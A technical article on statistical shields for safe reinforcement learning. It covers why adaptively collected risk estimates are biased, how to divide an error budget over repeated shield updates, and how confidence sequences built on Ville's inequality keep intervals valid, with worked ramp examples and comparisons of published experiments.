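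The effect occurs even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. Denrell proves that for any distribution, the final average is too low in expectation whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that sample means are also too low in expectation for adaptive procedures that meet certain natural conditions.

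A shield lets the agent keep sampling actions that look safe, so the estimated risk tends to be too high. Suppose a ramp has a true fall risk of 0.1, and a simple shield compares the observed frequency of falls with θ = 0.15. The robot makes 10 trips. If it falls at most once, the shield leaves the ramp open and the robot makes 90 more trips. Otherwise, the shield closes the ramp permanently.

| Result after 10 trips | Probability | Average observed risk at the end |
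|---|---|---|
| Ramp stays open | 0.74 | 0.095 |
| Ramp closes | 0.26 | 0.232 |
| Both cases together | 1 | 0.131 |

More data correct the errors caused by lucky samples but not those caused by unlucky ones. Bayesian estimation does not entirely remove this asymmetry. Denrell shows that if the prior is right, the learners' beliefs are correct on average, but with normal distributions a majority still end up underestimating the option.

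### Choosing the actions that look safest

An average over all actions can hide a problem with the ones the agent uses. Suppose ten routes each have a true risk of 0.2 and the agent has tried each 50 times. The lowest of the ten observed frequencies will be about 0.12 on average. An agent that takes the safest-looking route is therefore choosing the one whose risk its data underestimate most.

This selection makes the interval for the chosen action more likely to be wrong, so a separate guarantee for each interval would not be enough. The union bound over transitions limits the chance that at least one interval in the model is wrong, and the selection does not increase that chance. If all the intervals are correct at once, the interval for the chosen action is correct however the agent chose it.

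Even when the intervals are correct, the shield's fallback can lead the agent to take the more dangerous of two actions. Suppose a familiar route has a risk of 0.10 and 2,000 visits, while a safer route has a risk of 0.02 but only 50 visits. If the observed frequencies match the true risks, the upper ends of the Hoeffding intervals at an error level of 0.0001 are 0.15 for the familiar route and 0.33 for the safer one. Both exceed a threshold of 0.05, so the shield falls back to allowing the route with the lower worst-case risk, which is the familiar one, even though its true risk is five times as high.

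Brorholt and colleagues observed behaviour like this in their aircraft environment, where the agent has to keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane. The agent visits rewarding states more often, so the intervals for those states become narrower and the states look safer than ones it has rarely seen. The shield mostly used its fallback in this environment. They report that it then kept the agent on the imperfect route it had found first, even though a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best case inside the intervals, let the agent explore more states unless experience indicated that they were unsafe.

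### Results for different update frequencies

Brorholt and colleagues tried five update frequencies and repeated each run 100 times. They used the true transition probabilities to calculate the probability that the final policy violates the specification, so these figures have no sampling error from evaluation episodes. All runs used θ = 0.05.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
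|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

In the antlion environment, the agent must get past a predator, and in sinkholes it must avoid holes on the way to its goals. In gravity, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The fifth environment, crossroads, had no violations at any update frequency.

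Less frequent updates made the final policy safer in the aircraft environment. One plausible reason is that an early shield, computed from little data, commits the agent to a poor route before it has seen the alternatives. In the gravity environment, more frequent updates made the final policy safer, but the agent seems to have been safe mainly because it stayed away from the riskier checkpoints. Its average reward was −2.32 with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 12.92 with updates every 2,000. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes.

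Frequent updates can also hurt learning, because the agent has to adapt each time a new shield changes which actions are available. In antlion, the average reward was about −10.7 with updates every 250 episodes and 5.3 with updates every 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single frequency is best for all environments.

These results do not test whether repeated updates reduce coverage, because the runs used the default estimator, which updates intervals linearly and has no coverage guarantee. The shield's fallback or its disregard of past risk can also make a final policy unsafe, even if every interval is correct. In the aircraft environment, the risk exceeded 5% at every update frequency, and the shield's frequent use of its fallback is enough to explain that.

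As with simulator samples, an experimenter could test coverage directly by running the Hoeffding version many times and counting the runs in which any interval misses the true value at any update. If none of 100 runs had a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a run having one would be about 3%, far below the 0.9 from the union bound.

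## Dividing the error budget over planned recomputations

If each shield update uses the whole error budget δ, the bound on the total error grows with the number of updates. The simplest fix is to give each update a share of δ, with the shares summing to at most δ.

### A share for every look

Suppose a designer decides, before seeing any data, to compute an interval after n₁ samples, again after n₂ samples, and so on, perhaps without end. Statisticians call each of these planned computations a look. Look i has its own error level δᵢ, and the levels satisfy

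δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … ≤ δ.

Kueffner and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals at all the looks then contain the true probability p. Because the designer fixed nᵢ in advance, the fixed-sample guarantee applies, and the interval at look i misses p with probability at most δᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses p is at most the sum of the δᵢ, which is at most δ. The argument works for infinitely many looks and for any fixed-sample formula, including Clopper–Pearson.

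The designer can now stop at any look for any reason. Suppose the ramp's true risk is 0.16 and the threshold is θ = 0.15. If each look uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, the upper end at look i falls below the true risk with probability at most δᵢ/2. For δ = 0.1, the chance that the ramp ever opens is therefore at most 5%, however long the designer continues.

If all the intervals contain p, so does their intersection, which Kueffner and colleagues suggest using. A shield's intervals can then only shrink, so an action that once meets the threshold never fails it later. But an early mistake lasts longer. Suppose a ramp has a risk of 0.25, and an unlucky first interval has an upper end of 0.14. The shield keeps the ramp open until the lower end of some later interval passes 0.14. The intersection is then empty, so at least one interval was wrong. A shield that uses only the latest interval closes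 the ramp sooner, as soon as that interval's upper end exceeds 0.15.

### How quickly to spend the budget

If the designer knows that the interval will be computed m times, each computation can have an equal share of the error budget, δ/m. This widens the interval only slightly. At an error level of 0.0001 per transition, Hoeffding's interval becomes 11% wider with nine computations and 17% wider with 39.

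Without a limit on the number of looks, the shares have to shrink. One rule makes them proportional to 1/i². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares are

δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²).

Another rule halves the share each time, so that δᵢ = δ/2ⁱ. The table compares the two rules for one transition, with δ = 0.1 and the interval computed every 1,000 samples. The third column gives Hoeffding's radius if the interval is computed only once, at that row's sample count, using the whole error budget.

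| Look | Samples | Whole budget | Inverse-square | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0418 | 0.0429 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.0173 | 0.0259 | 0.0254 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0201 | 0.0223 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0080 | 0.0190 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.0187 |

Halving gives slightly narrower intervals at looks 2 to 5, but after that it falls behind and almost stops improving. Its radius at look i is

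√( (ln(2/δ) + i ln 2) / (2000 i) ),

which is always greater than √(ln 2 / 2000) ≈ 0.0186. Each look adds 1,000 samples to the denominator's count, but it also adds ln 2 to the numerator, and in the long run the two effects cancel. Corollary 1 of Kueffner and colleagues generalises this. With equally spaced looks and shares that shrink by a constant factor, the worst-case width of any standard interval fails to converge to zero.

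A shield can therefore block a safe action forever. Suppose the ramp's true risk is 0.14 and θ = 0.15, so the shield typically opens the ramp once the radius is below 0.01. This happens at look 59 with inverse-square shares, but with halving the interval's upper end settles near 0.159, which is above θ, so collecting more data does not help.

Inverse-square spending also needs more samples than a single planned look. It reaches a radius of 0.0122 after 36,000 samples, compared with 10,000 for the single look. Shares that shrink more slowly leave more of the budget for later looks and less for early ones. If the share for look i is proportional to 1/i^1.1, the radius at look 100 falls from 0.0080 to 0.0072, but the radius at look 1 rises from 0.0418 to 0.0517.

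### Where to place the looks

The designer also chooses the gaps between looks. Theorem 2 of Kueffner and colleagues covers intervals whose worst-case width is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), as it is for Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson up to constant factors. At look i, the width is then proportional to

√( ln(1/δᵢ) / nᵢ ).

The intervals keep shrinking only if the number of samples grows faster than ln(1/δᵢ). The table shows approximately how much each combination adds to ln(1/δ) in the numerator after n samples.

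| Spacing of looks | Inverse-square shares | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: nᵢ = b·i | 2 ln(n/b) | (n/b) ln 2 |
| Polynomial: nᵢ = b·iᶜ | (2/c) ln(n/b) | (n/b)^(1/c) ln 2 |
| Exponential: nᵢ = b·cⁱ | 2 ln log_c(n/b) | log_c(n/b) · ln 2 |

On any schedule, inverse-square shares eventually give intervals at least as narrow as halving does, but with exponential spacing the difference stays small for a long time. If the first recomputation comes at 1,000 samples and each later one at double the last, the seventh comes at 64,000 samples, where the radius is 0.0076 with inverse-square shares and 0.0078 with halving. With a recomputation every 1,000 samples instead, the radii at 64,000 samples are 0.0096 and 0.0192, respectively.

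With wide gaps, the interval stays the same for longer between looks. Just before the eighth look, at 128,000 samples, the doubling schedule still has a radius of 0.0076, while inverse-square shares with a look every 1,000 samples give 0.0072. A schedule with a look each time the sample count grows by a fifth gives 0.0066 at that point, but at 64,000 samples its radius is 0.0094, compared with 0.0076 for doubling.

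### A model checker that halves its budget

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) applies halving to a model-checking loop that samples until its bounds are tight. In each round, the algorithm simulates a set number of paths from the initial state, choosing the actions that look best under the current bounds.

In round i, the algorithm divides an error budget of δ/2ⁱ among the transitions. It does not know how many successors a state-action pair has, so it allows for the largest possible number, 1/p_min. For a model with six pairs and p_min = 0.5, it therefore divides the budget into 12 shares. Ashok and colleagues state an "anytime" guarantee that the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ no matter when the user stops the algorithm.

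In the paper's experiments, every round had 10,000 simulated paths. The intervals stop shrinking when equal rounds like these are combined with halving. For a pair that the agent visits about once per path, the radius cannot fall much below √(ln 2 / 20,000) ≈ 0.006. For a pair that it visits in one path out of a hundred, the limit is about 0.06. Ashok and colleagues leave the length of the rounds open and prove convergence only for a specially constructed sequence of lengths, which they describe as infeasibly large. Making each round twice as long as the one before is enough to remove the limit for a pair whose visits grow in proportion to the number of paths.

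The published results look better than these limits suggest, but the reported gaps between the bounds may be smaller than the algorithm as described would achieve. Kueffner and colleagues, whose paper Weininger also co-wrote, report that the original code had a bug and did not distribute the error budget properly. In the published results, when the algorithm was given the number of successors, the gap fell below 0.01 within 30 minutes on 15 of 16 models, although on some models the exact answer follows from the graph alone. For their own comparison, Kueffner and colleagues reimplemented the method with the bug corrected and with rounds that double in length.

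The proof has a gap even with the corrected code. Theorem 1 requires sample sizes fixed in advance, but Ashok and colleagues fix the number of simulated paths instead, so the number of visits to a particular pair still depends on earlier outcomes. Choosing promising actions strengthens this dependence, because an action that looks poor early on gets few further visits.

Even an interval computed only once can have a miss probability above its error level, because the visit counts can depend on the outcomes, as they do when the robot leaves the ramp after five identical outcomes. Ashok and colleagues argue that each round uses a fixed set of simulations and therefore fixed visit counts. The counts are fixed by the time the algorithm computes the intervals, but the outcomes have already affected them.

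### UCRL2 and the doubling of visit counts

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, a well-known algorithm whose proof allows for random counts. UCRL2 collects reward while learning an unknown MDP. It repeatedly finds the most favourable MDP compatible with its data and follows a nearly optimal policy for that MDP. Its confidence regions would work equally well for a robust shield, which would look for the least favourable compatible MDP instead.

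Suppose the algorithm recomputes its policy at step t. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let N be the number of earlier visits to a state-action pair. UCRL2 accepts a candidate distribution over next states if the absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / max{1, N} ).

It accepts a candidate mean reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it differs from the observed average by at most

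√( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2 max{1, N}) ).

To show that these regions are valid, Jaksch and colleagues first fix the count n. The first limit then fails with probability at most δ/(20t⁷SA), and the second with probability at most δ/(60t⁷SA). Adding these errors over all t − 1 possible positive counts and all SA pairs gives a total below δ/(15t⁶) at step t. The same union over counts also corrects intervals from a log. Adding the errors over every step t gives less than 0.07δ, so all the regions are correct at all times with probability well above 1 − δ.

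The algorithm could therefore recompute its policy at every step without losing coverage. But it recomputes only when the number of visits to some pair has doubled since the last recomputation, or after the first visit to a new pair. This saves computation and limits the reward lost by switching policies too often.

The doubling rule keeps the number of recomputations logarithmic in the number of steps. Let K(s, a) be the number of times that a doubling of an already visited pair triggers a recomputation. Each such doubling multiplies the pair's count by 2, so after T steps the count is at least 2^K(s, a) − 1. Adding over all pairs gives

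T ≥ Σ (2^K(s, a) − 1).

Let m be the number of policies the algorithm has computed. One is the initial policy, at most SA follow first visits, and doublings trigger the rest, so the K(s, a) add up to at least m − 1 − SA. For a given total, the sum of the powers of 2 is smallest when all the K(s, a) are equal. Therefore

T ≥ SA · (2^((m − 1)/SA − 1) − 1).

Solving for m gives, for T ≥ SA,

m ≤ SA log₂(8T/SA).

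The gridworld in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments has 225 states and five actions, so this allows at most about 14,400 recomputations in a million steps. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) proves the same bound for a rule that recomputes once the counts have together grown by the equivalent of one doubling, even if no single count has doubled.

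Anyone who takes the UCRL2 regions for a shield should avoid the printed formula for transitions. The absolute differences between two distributions can add up to at most 2, so a limit above 2 excludes nothing. In the same gridworld, with t = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1, the printed limit stays above 2 until a pair has about 14,500 visits. The proof first derives the smaller limit

√( 2 ln(2^S · 20SAt⁷/δ) / N )

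and then rounds it up to a simpler expression. The smaller limit is just as valid and falls below 2 after 133 visits. At any given count, it is about a tenth of the printed one.

### Looks planned in visits to each pair

UCRL2 needs a union over all counts, even though it recomputes relatively rarely, because when one pair's count doubles, it also recomputes the regions for every other pair at whatever count that pair has. Any schedule set in steps, simulated paths or episodes has this problem. Brorholt and colleagues update their shield every 1,000 episodes, but by then the ramp may have had 40 visits or 400, depending partly on how the earlier trips ended.

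The designer can fix this by planning the recomputations separately for each state-action pair, at set numbers of visits to that pair, for example 100, 200, 400 and 800. Whenever the designer wants a new shield, they use each pair's interval from the last planned count it has reached. For a pair with 250 visits, that interval is based on the first 200, and the other 50 are not used until the count reaches 400. A pair that has not reached its first planned count keeps the interval [0, 1].

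The proof reuses the list written in advance. The interval at look i depends only on the first nᵢ entries of the pair's list, so

P(at least nᵢ visits occur and the interval from the first nᵢ misses p) ≤ δᵢ.

The error probabilities for a transition sum to at most δ over the planned recomputations. A union bound over transitions extends the guarantee to the whole model, so all the intervals that any shield uses are simultaneously correct with the stated probability.

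The error bound no longer depends on how often the shield is updated. The designer can recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes, every 250 or after each one, and can choose when to do so based on the data, because each new shield only reuses intervals that the budget already covers. With 39 shields, the bound falls from 3.9, when each shield has its own budget of 0.1, to 0.1 for the whole run.

Separate schedules also help pairs that the agent rarely visits. If the designer divides the budget among rounds first, as Ashok and colleagues do, a rare pair loses budget in every round even when it gains no data. Suppose δ = 0.1 for one transition and its pair has 100 visits by round 20. With an error level of δ/2²⁰, Hoeffding's radius is 0.290. If the transition instead has its own schedule, with the first planned look at 100 visits, inverse-square spending gives a radius of 0.132.

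Planned recomputations would widen the intervals for Brorholt and colleagues' shield only modestly. Suppose a transition has an error budget of 0.0001 and its state-action pair has 250 visits at the end of training. Hoeffding's radius would be 0.141 if the number of visits had been fixed at 250 in advance. If the interval is instead recomputed at 100, 200, 400 and so on visits, with inverse-square shares of the budget, the radius is 0.172. Slightly more than half of the increase comes from ignoring the 50 visits after the last recomputation, and the rest comes from dividing the budget.

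Dividing the error budget over planned recomputations would make UCRL2's regions much smaller. If the region for each state-action pair is recomputed only after 1, 2, 4, 8 visits and so on, it is recomputed at most 20 times in a million steps, so the designer can replace the union bound over steps and counts with 20 equal shares of the error budget. In the gridworld, if the designer knows that each action has at most five successors, the transition limit falls below 2 after 8 visits, while UCRL2's unrounded formula needs 57 visits with the same knowledge.

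Some textbook versions of the algorithm handle the counts differently. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) puts the total number of episodes inside the logarithm, so the designer must choose it before training. RL Theory's *Tabular MDPs* plans a look at every visit and gives the n-th visit a share proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)). These fractions sum to 1, so the method can use all the data and training can run for any length of time. But looking at every visit widens the intervals. For one transition with δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding radius after 10,000 visits is 0.0327 with these shares, compared with 0.0201 with inverse-square shares and a look every 1,000 visits.

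## Intervals valid after every sample: confidence sequences in online model checking

A schedule of planned looks gives valid intervals, but visits between two looks go unused until the next look. A confidence sequence updates the interval after every visit, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its intervals contain the true probability. Applying a union bound with a look planned at every visit gives the same guarantee, but the intervals are wider than necessary because the bound doesn't account for the data that neighbouring intervals share. Narrower constructions use a martingale to bound the whole sequence at once.

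### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity is large at one given moment. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a version that covers all moments together. Let M₀ = 1, and let M₁, M₂, … be non-negative values whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds the current one. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

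To prove this, stop the process when it first reaches 1/δ, or at step N if it has not done so by then. Stopping cannot raise the expected value, so the expected value of the stopped process is still at most 1. In the runs that reached 1/δ, the stopped value is at least 1/δ, and in the others it is at least 0. Therefore

(1/δ) · P(the process reaches 1/δ by step N) ≤ 1.

The probability of reaching 1/δ by step N is therefore at most δ. Since this holds for every N, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is also at most δ.

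A gambler who starts with 1 coin, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 coins. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as quite tight in practice. It is loose mainly because the last step usually takes the process slightly past 1/δ instead of exactly to it. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

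### Testing one candidate at a time

To build a confidence sequence for the ramp's fall probability p, we collect evidence against each candidate value q separately. Before every trip, we use the earlier trips to predict the probability u of a fall. After the trip, we multiply a running product Mₙ(q), which starts at 1, by

u/q if the robot fell, or (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it did not.

The product grows when the predictions fit the outcomes better than q does. If q is the true probability, the expected value of the next factor is

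q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1.

The expected product therefore stays at 1, whatever rule we use for the predictions, as long as we make each one before its trip. So Mₙ(p) is a martingale, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The confidence sequence keeps the candidates that have not accumulated that much evidence against them:

Iₙ = { q : Mₙ(q) ≤ 1/δ }.

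An interval misses p only if Mₙ(p) exceeds 1/δ, so the chance that any interval in the series misses p is at most δ.

Kueffner and colleagues prove this for any prediction rule (Theorem 4) and show that the intervals shrink to p if the predictions converge to p. The logarithm of the product is convex in q, with its minimum at the observed frequency, so the kept candidates form an interval. Each end can be found by bisection.

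The most obvious prediction is the observed frequency so far, which Kueffner and colleagues call the maximum likelihood version. Taken literally, their formula predicts a fall with probability 0 if the robot starts with a series of safe trips. The first fall then permanently makes the product 0 for every q. The interval still covers the true probability, but only because it stays at [0, 1] forever. The method did well in their experiments, so their code presumably avoids predictions of exactly 0.

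A uniform Beta mixture avoids the problem by averaging over all possible fall probabilities, weighted by how well they explain the data so far. After k falls in n trips, it predicts a fall with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is never 0 or 1. The product then has a simple form:

Mₙ(q) = 1 / ( (n + 1) · P(K = k) ),

where P(K = k) is the binomial probability of exactly k falls in n trips if the true risk is q. The interval keeps q as long as this probability is at least δ/(n + 1).

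### Five falls in a hundred trips

With 5 falls in 100 trips and δ = 0.1, we keep every q for which the binomial probability of exactly 5 falls is at least 0.1/101 ≈ 0.00099. This gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.152. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data is narrower, from 0.020 to 0.102, but its guarantee holds only for a single sample size chosen in advance.

A shield with θ = 0.15 keeps the ramp closed on these data because the product for q = 0.15 is 8.8, and it must exceed 10 to rule that value out. Two more safe trips would raise the product to 10.8 and open the ramp. This designer can keep adding trips until that happens and the interval stays valid, unlike a designer who repeats a fixed-sample calculation.

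A designer who checks the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run has a 10.4% probability of wrongly opening the ramp with a true risk of 0.16 within 100 runs. With the wider Beta sequence, the designer cannot open that ramp before run 37, and the probability of wrongly opening it within 100 runs is about 0.3% by exact calculation. Ville's inequality keeps the probability of ever wrongly opening it below 10%, even with unlimited runs.

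A designer who has some idea of the risk can use it to narrow the interval. If the mixture uses a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which favours low risks and has a mean of 0.05, the interval for the same data runs from 0.012 to 0.126, and the ramp opens at once. A poor choice of distribution widens the interval but does not affect its coverage, as long as the designer makes that choice before seeing the data.

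The same sequence also fixes the test for unseen successors. With p_min = 0.01, ruling out any other outcome takes 907 runs that all end at the dock, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson, but the designer can keep collecting runs until the test passes.

### Stitching and betting

The bound with a prechosen λ, which we used for logged data, is already a confidence sequence, but its radius never falls below λ/8. Howard and colleagues remove that limit by stitching many such bounds together. They divide the visits into stretches, each for example twice as long as the one before, and give each stretch its own λ and its own share of δ. Within a stretch, Ville's inequality covers every visit, so the union bound has to cover only the stretches. For outcomes between 0 and 1, one version of their formula gives the radius

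0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n ).

The term ln ln(2n) appears because the number of stretches grows like ln n, and dividing δ among them adds a term that grows like the logarithm of that number. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. The term grows so slowly that at δ = 0.1 the radius is 1.6 times Hoeffding's after 100 visits and 1.7 times after a million.

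The table compares the upper ends of the intervals when exactly 5% of trips end in a fall and δ = 0.1. The values in the second and third columns are valid only for a single look planned in advance.

| Visits | Clopper–Pearson, one look | Hoeffding, one look | Beta sequence | Stitched sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
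| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

For a rare event like this, the Beta sequence's upper limit is lower than that of a single Hoeffding interval, even though the Beta sequence is valid after every visit. Its width contains a term in ln n, while the stitched sequence's contains ln ln n, so the stitched sequence eventually becomes narrower. Even for an event with probability one half, where the stitched formula does best, that takes about half a million visits. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only when a simple closed form is essential.

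The schedules from the previous section remain competitive with the Beta sequence. If the first look comes at 100 visits and the count doubles before each later look, inverse-square shares give Clopper–Pearson an upper end of 0.110 after 5 falls in 100 trips. If falls continue at the same rate, the Beta sequence's upper end is still above 0.110 just before the second look. But the schedule provides no information before visit 100, and the designer has to guess a useful starting point.

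Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, generalise the running product to any outcome X between 0 and 1. A gambler bets against the claim that the mean is m, and each observation multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ(X − m).

The gambler may use all the earlier observations to choose λ, as long as the capital cannot become negative. If m is the true mean, the expected factor is 1, so the interval keeps every m for which the capital is still below 1/δ. When X is 0 or 1, the likelihood ratio is such a bet, with λ = (u − q)/(q(1 − q)). *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals also correspond to betting strategies. A strategy based on Bernstein's inequality adapts to the variance of the observations, which makes its intervals narrower for rare events.

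### One test for a whole next-state distribution

An action with many successors needs many intervals, and each gets only a fraction of the error budget. The worst-case calculation can also set the probabilities of several dangerous successors near their upper bounds at once, even though the data make that combination very unlikely.

Kueffner and colleagues avoid both problems by testing candidates Q for the whole next-state distribution. After each visit, they multiply the product for Q by a factor equal to the predicted probability of the observed next state divided by its probability under Q. If Q is the true distribution, the expected factor is again 1. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of candidates whose product is at most 1/δ contains the true distribution after every visit (Theorem 5).

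A shield needs the lowest probability of staying safe that any distribution in this set allows. Let N(r) be the number of times the action led to successor r, and let V(r) be the probability of staying safe from there. If every successor has appeared at least once and their V(r) are not all equal, the worst distribution normally has the form

Q(r) proportional to N(r) / (η + V(r)),

where η is a single number that puts Q on the boundary of the set (Theorem 6). A smaller η shifts more probability to dangerous successors. The problem therefore reduces to a search for one number, however many successors there are.

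Suppose 100 ramp trips end in 5 falls, 15 skids and 80 arrivals at the dock, and the probabilities of staying safe after these outcomes are 0, 0.8 and 1, respectively. With δ = 0.1 and predictions that average uniformly over all distributions, η is about 0.33. The worst distribution assigns probability 0.171 to a fall, 0.150 to a skid and 0.679 to the dock, for a risk of 0.201. Three separate Beta intervals, each with error probability δ/3, give a risk of 0.203, so the joint test is only slightly tighter here.

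The difference grows with the number of successors. Suppose an action has ten successors, five of them unsafe, and each occurs 100 times in 1,000 visits. The separate intervals allow a risk of up to 0.67, while the joint test allows up to 0.61.

The set of kept distributions does not depend on V, so if it contains the true distribution, the bound is correct for every V at once, however the algorithm computed V. This matters because the values V(r) come from the same data as the set, through the estimates for other states, and change with every update.

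### A policy that may use all past data

The model-checking loops described earlier divide the error budget among rounds and then among transitions. Kueffner and colleagues instead divide it among the state-action pairs at the start and run a separate confidence sequence for each pair. They justify this with the Markov property. That property was not enough to justify treating random visit counts as fixed, but it is enough here because Ville's inequality does not need a fixed count.

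The product for the ramp stays the same when the agent does something else. When the agent takes the ramp, the product is multiplied by a factor whose expected value is 1 under the true probability, because the agent chose the action before the outcome occurred. In both cases, the product's expected next value given the entire past equals its current value, so the product is a martingale over all the agent's steps, and the guarantee holds at every step.

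The proof does not restrict how the agent chooses its actions, so the policy can depend on all earlier outcomes, rewards, the current shield and the intervals themselves. The agent might abandon the ramp after one fall or return to it a thousand episodes later. The products for different pairs can depend on each other through the policy, but by the union bound over transitions, the probability that any interval is ever wrong is still at most δ.

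As with looks planned separately for each pair, resynthesis therefore adds no error, however often it happens and whatever prompts it.

In our earlier example of Brorholt and colleagues' loop, a shield using Hoeffding's interval kept a ramp with a true risk of 0.05 closed for a whole training run of about 250 trips. With 12 falls in 250 trips, the Beta sequence has an upper end of 0.146 at the same error level of 0.0001, so a shield with θ = 0.15 opens the ramp. Clopper–Pearson on the doubling schedule does about as well here. Most of the gain comes from using an interval suited to rare events, and the confidence sequence is valid without a schedule.

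### Intersecting the intervals

As with planned looks, a designer can use the intersection of all the intervals so far without increasing the error probability. The intersection can be narrower than the current interval, because an unusual series of outcomes can temporarily move one end back outwards.

Intersecting the intervals also makes it possible to update a shield in the middle of an episode. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent's risk limit must be at least the smallest worst-case risk achievable from the current state. An update with intersected intervals can never raise this risk, so the limit remains achievable, whereas an ordinary update could raise the risk above the limit and leave the agent without a permitted choice.

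Their theorem assumes a fixed shield, but its proof extends to one that changes during the episode. Until an interval is wrong, each permitted choice keeps the expected next limit at or below the current one. The limit, stopped at the first wrong interval, is therefore a supermartingale that starts at θ and equals 1 at a violation, so a violation before any interval is wrong has probability at most θ. The chance that an interval is ever wrong is at most δ, so the probability of a violation during the episode is at most θ + δ, even if the shield changes after every step.

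### When no candidate remains

If the model is right, the intersection becomes empty with probability at most δ. It can also become empty because the model is wrong, for example if the ramp's risk has changed or the model treats two different ramps as one. The data alone cannot show whether the cause is chance or a wrong model, but a designer should not keep using a shield whose intervals contradict each other.

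An empty intersection is a slow way to detect a change in risk, though. Suppose the robot falls 50 times in its first 1,000 trips, giving a Beta interval from 0.029 to 0.078, and the true risk then rises to 0.25. Because the old safe trips still count in the product, it takes about 380 more trips, including about 95 falls, before a new interval lies entirely above the old one. Until then, a shield that uses the intersection with θ = 0.15 keeps the ramp open.

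A separate test of the interval itself can be much faster. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) describe monitors that bet against an interval MDP while the agent acts. Each bet multiplies the monitor's capital by a factor whose expected value must be at most 1 under every distribution the intervals allow. If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 1/α, then by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited run is at most α.

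For the ramp, a monitor could multiply its capital by 0.25/0.078 after a fall and by 0.75/0.922 after a safe trip. This bet is fair if the risk is 0.078 and unfavourable if the risk is lower. If the monitor starts when the risk rises to 0.25, its capital takes about 20 trips on average to reach 10. It takes longer if the monitor's guess of 0.25 is poor or if it has already lost capital on safe trips.

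Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every interval MDP monitor with a valid false-alarm limit, some betting monitor has the same limit and never raises its alarm later. The monitor they designed combines evidence from different transitions, which helps when an error is small at each state but has the same direction everywhere, such as one caused by an unexpected wind. In 925 monitoring tasks across 23 environments, it generally detected errors sooner than previous monitors and missed fewer.

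### The experiments

Kueffner and colleagues built their confidence sequences into a model checker that repeatedly simulates paths from the initial state, choosing the actions that currently look most likely to reach the goal. Because the intervals are valid after every visit, the model checker can update its bounds locally as data arrive and use them to decide where to sample next. It stops when the bounds at the initial state are within the required precision.

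They compared 20 methods on benchmark models with between 62 and about 345,000 states, including communication protocols, a sensor network and a small Pac-Man game. They ran each experiment ten times with a limit of 120 seconds per run. A method's score is the geometric mean, over the models, of the number of samples it needed relative to the best method on the same model. A timeout counts as twice the worst method's result.

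| Method | How it uses the error budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value test on whole distributions | Confidence sequence per pair | 1.3 |
| Uniform Beta test | Confidence sequence per pair | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, halving shares | Planned looks per pair | 1.6 |
| Betting, Bernstein version | Confidence sequence per pair | 1.8 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | Confidence sequence per pair | 2.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson, inverse-square shares | Rounds for the whole model | 5.9 |
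| Betting, Hoeffding version | Confidence sequence per pair | 11 |
| Clopper–Pearson, halving shares | Rounds for the whole model | 19 |
| Reimplementation of the 2019 method | Rounds for the whole model | 50 |

The value test timed out on one model, and its score excluding that model is 1.1. The 2019 method is the halving algorithm of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, with its bug corrected.

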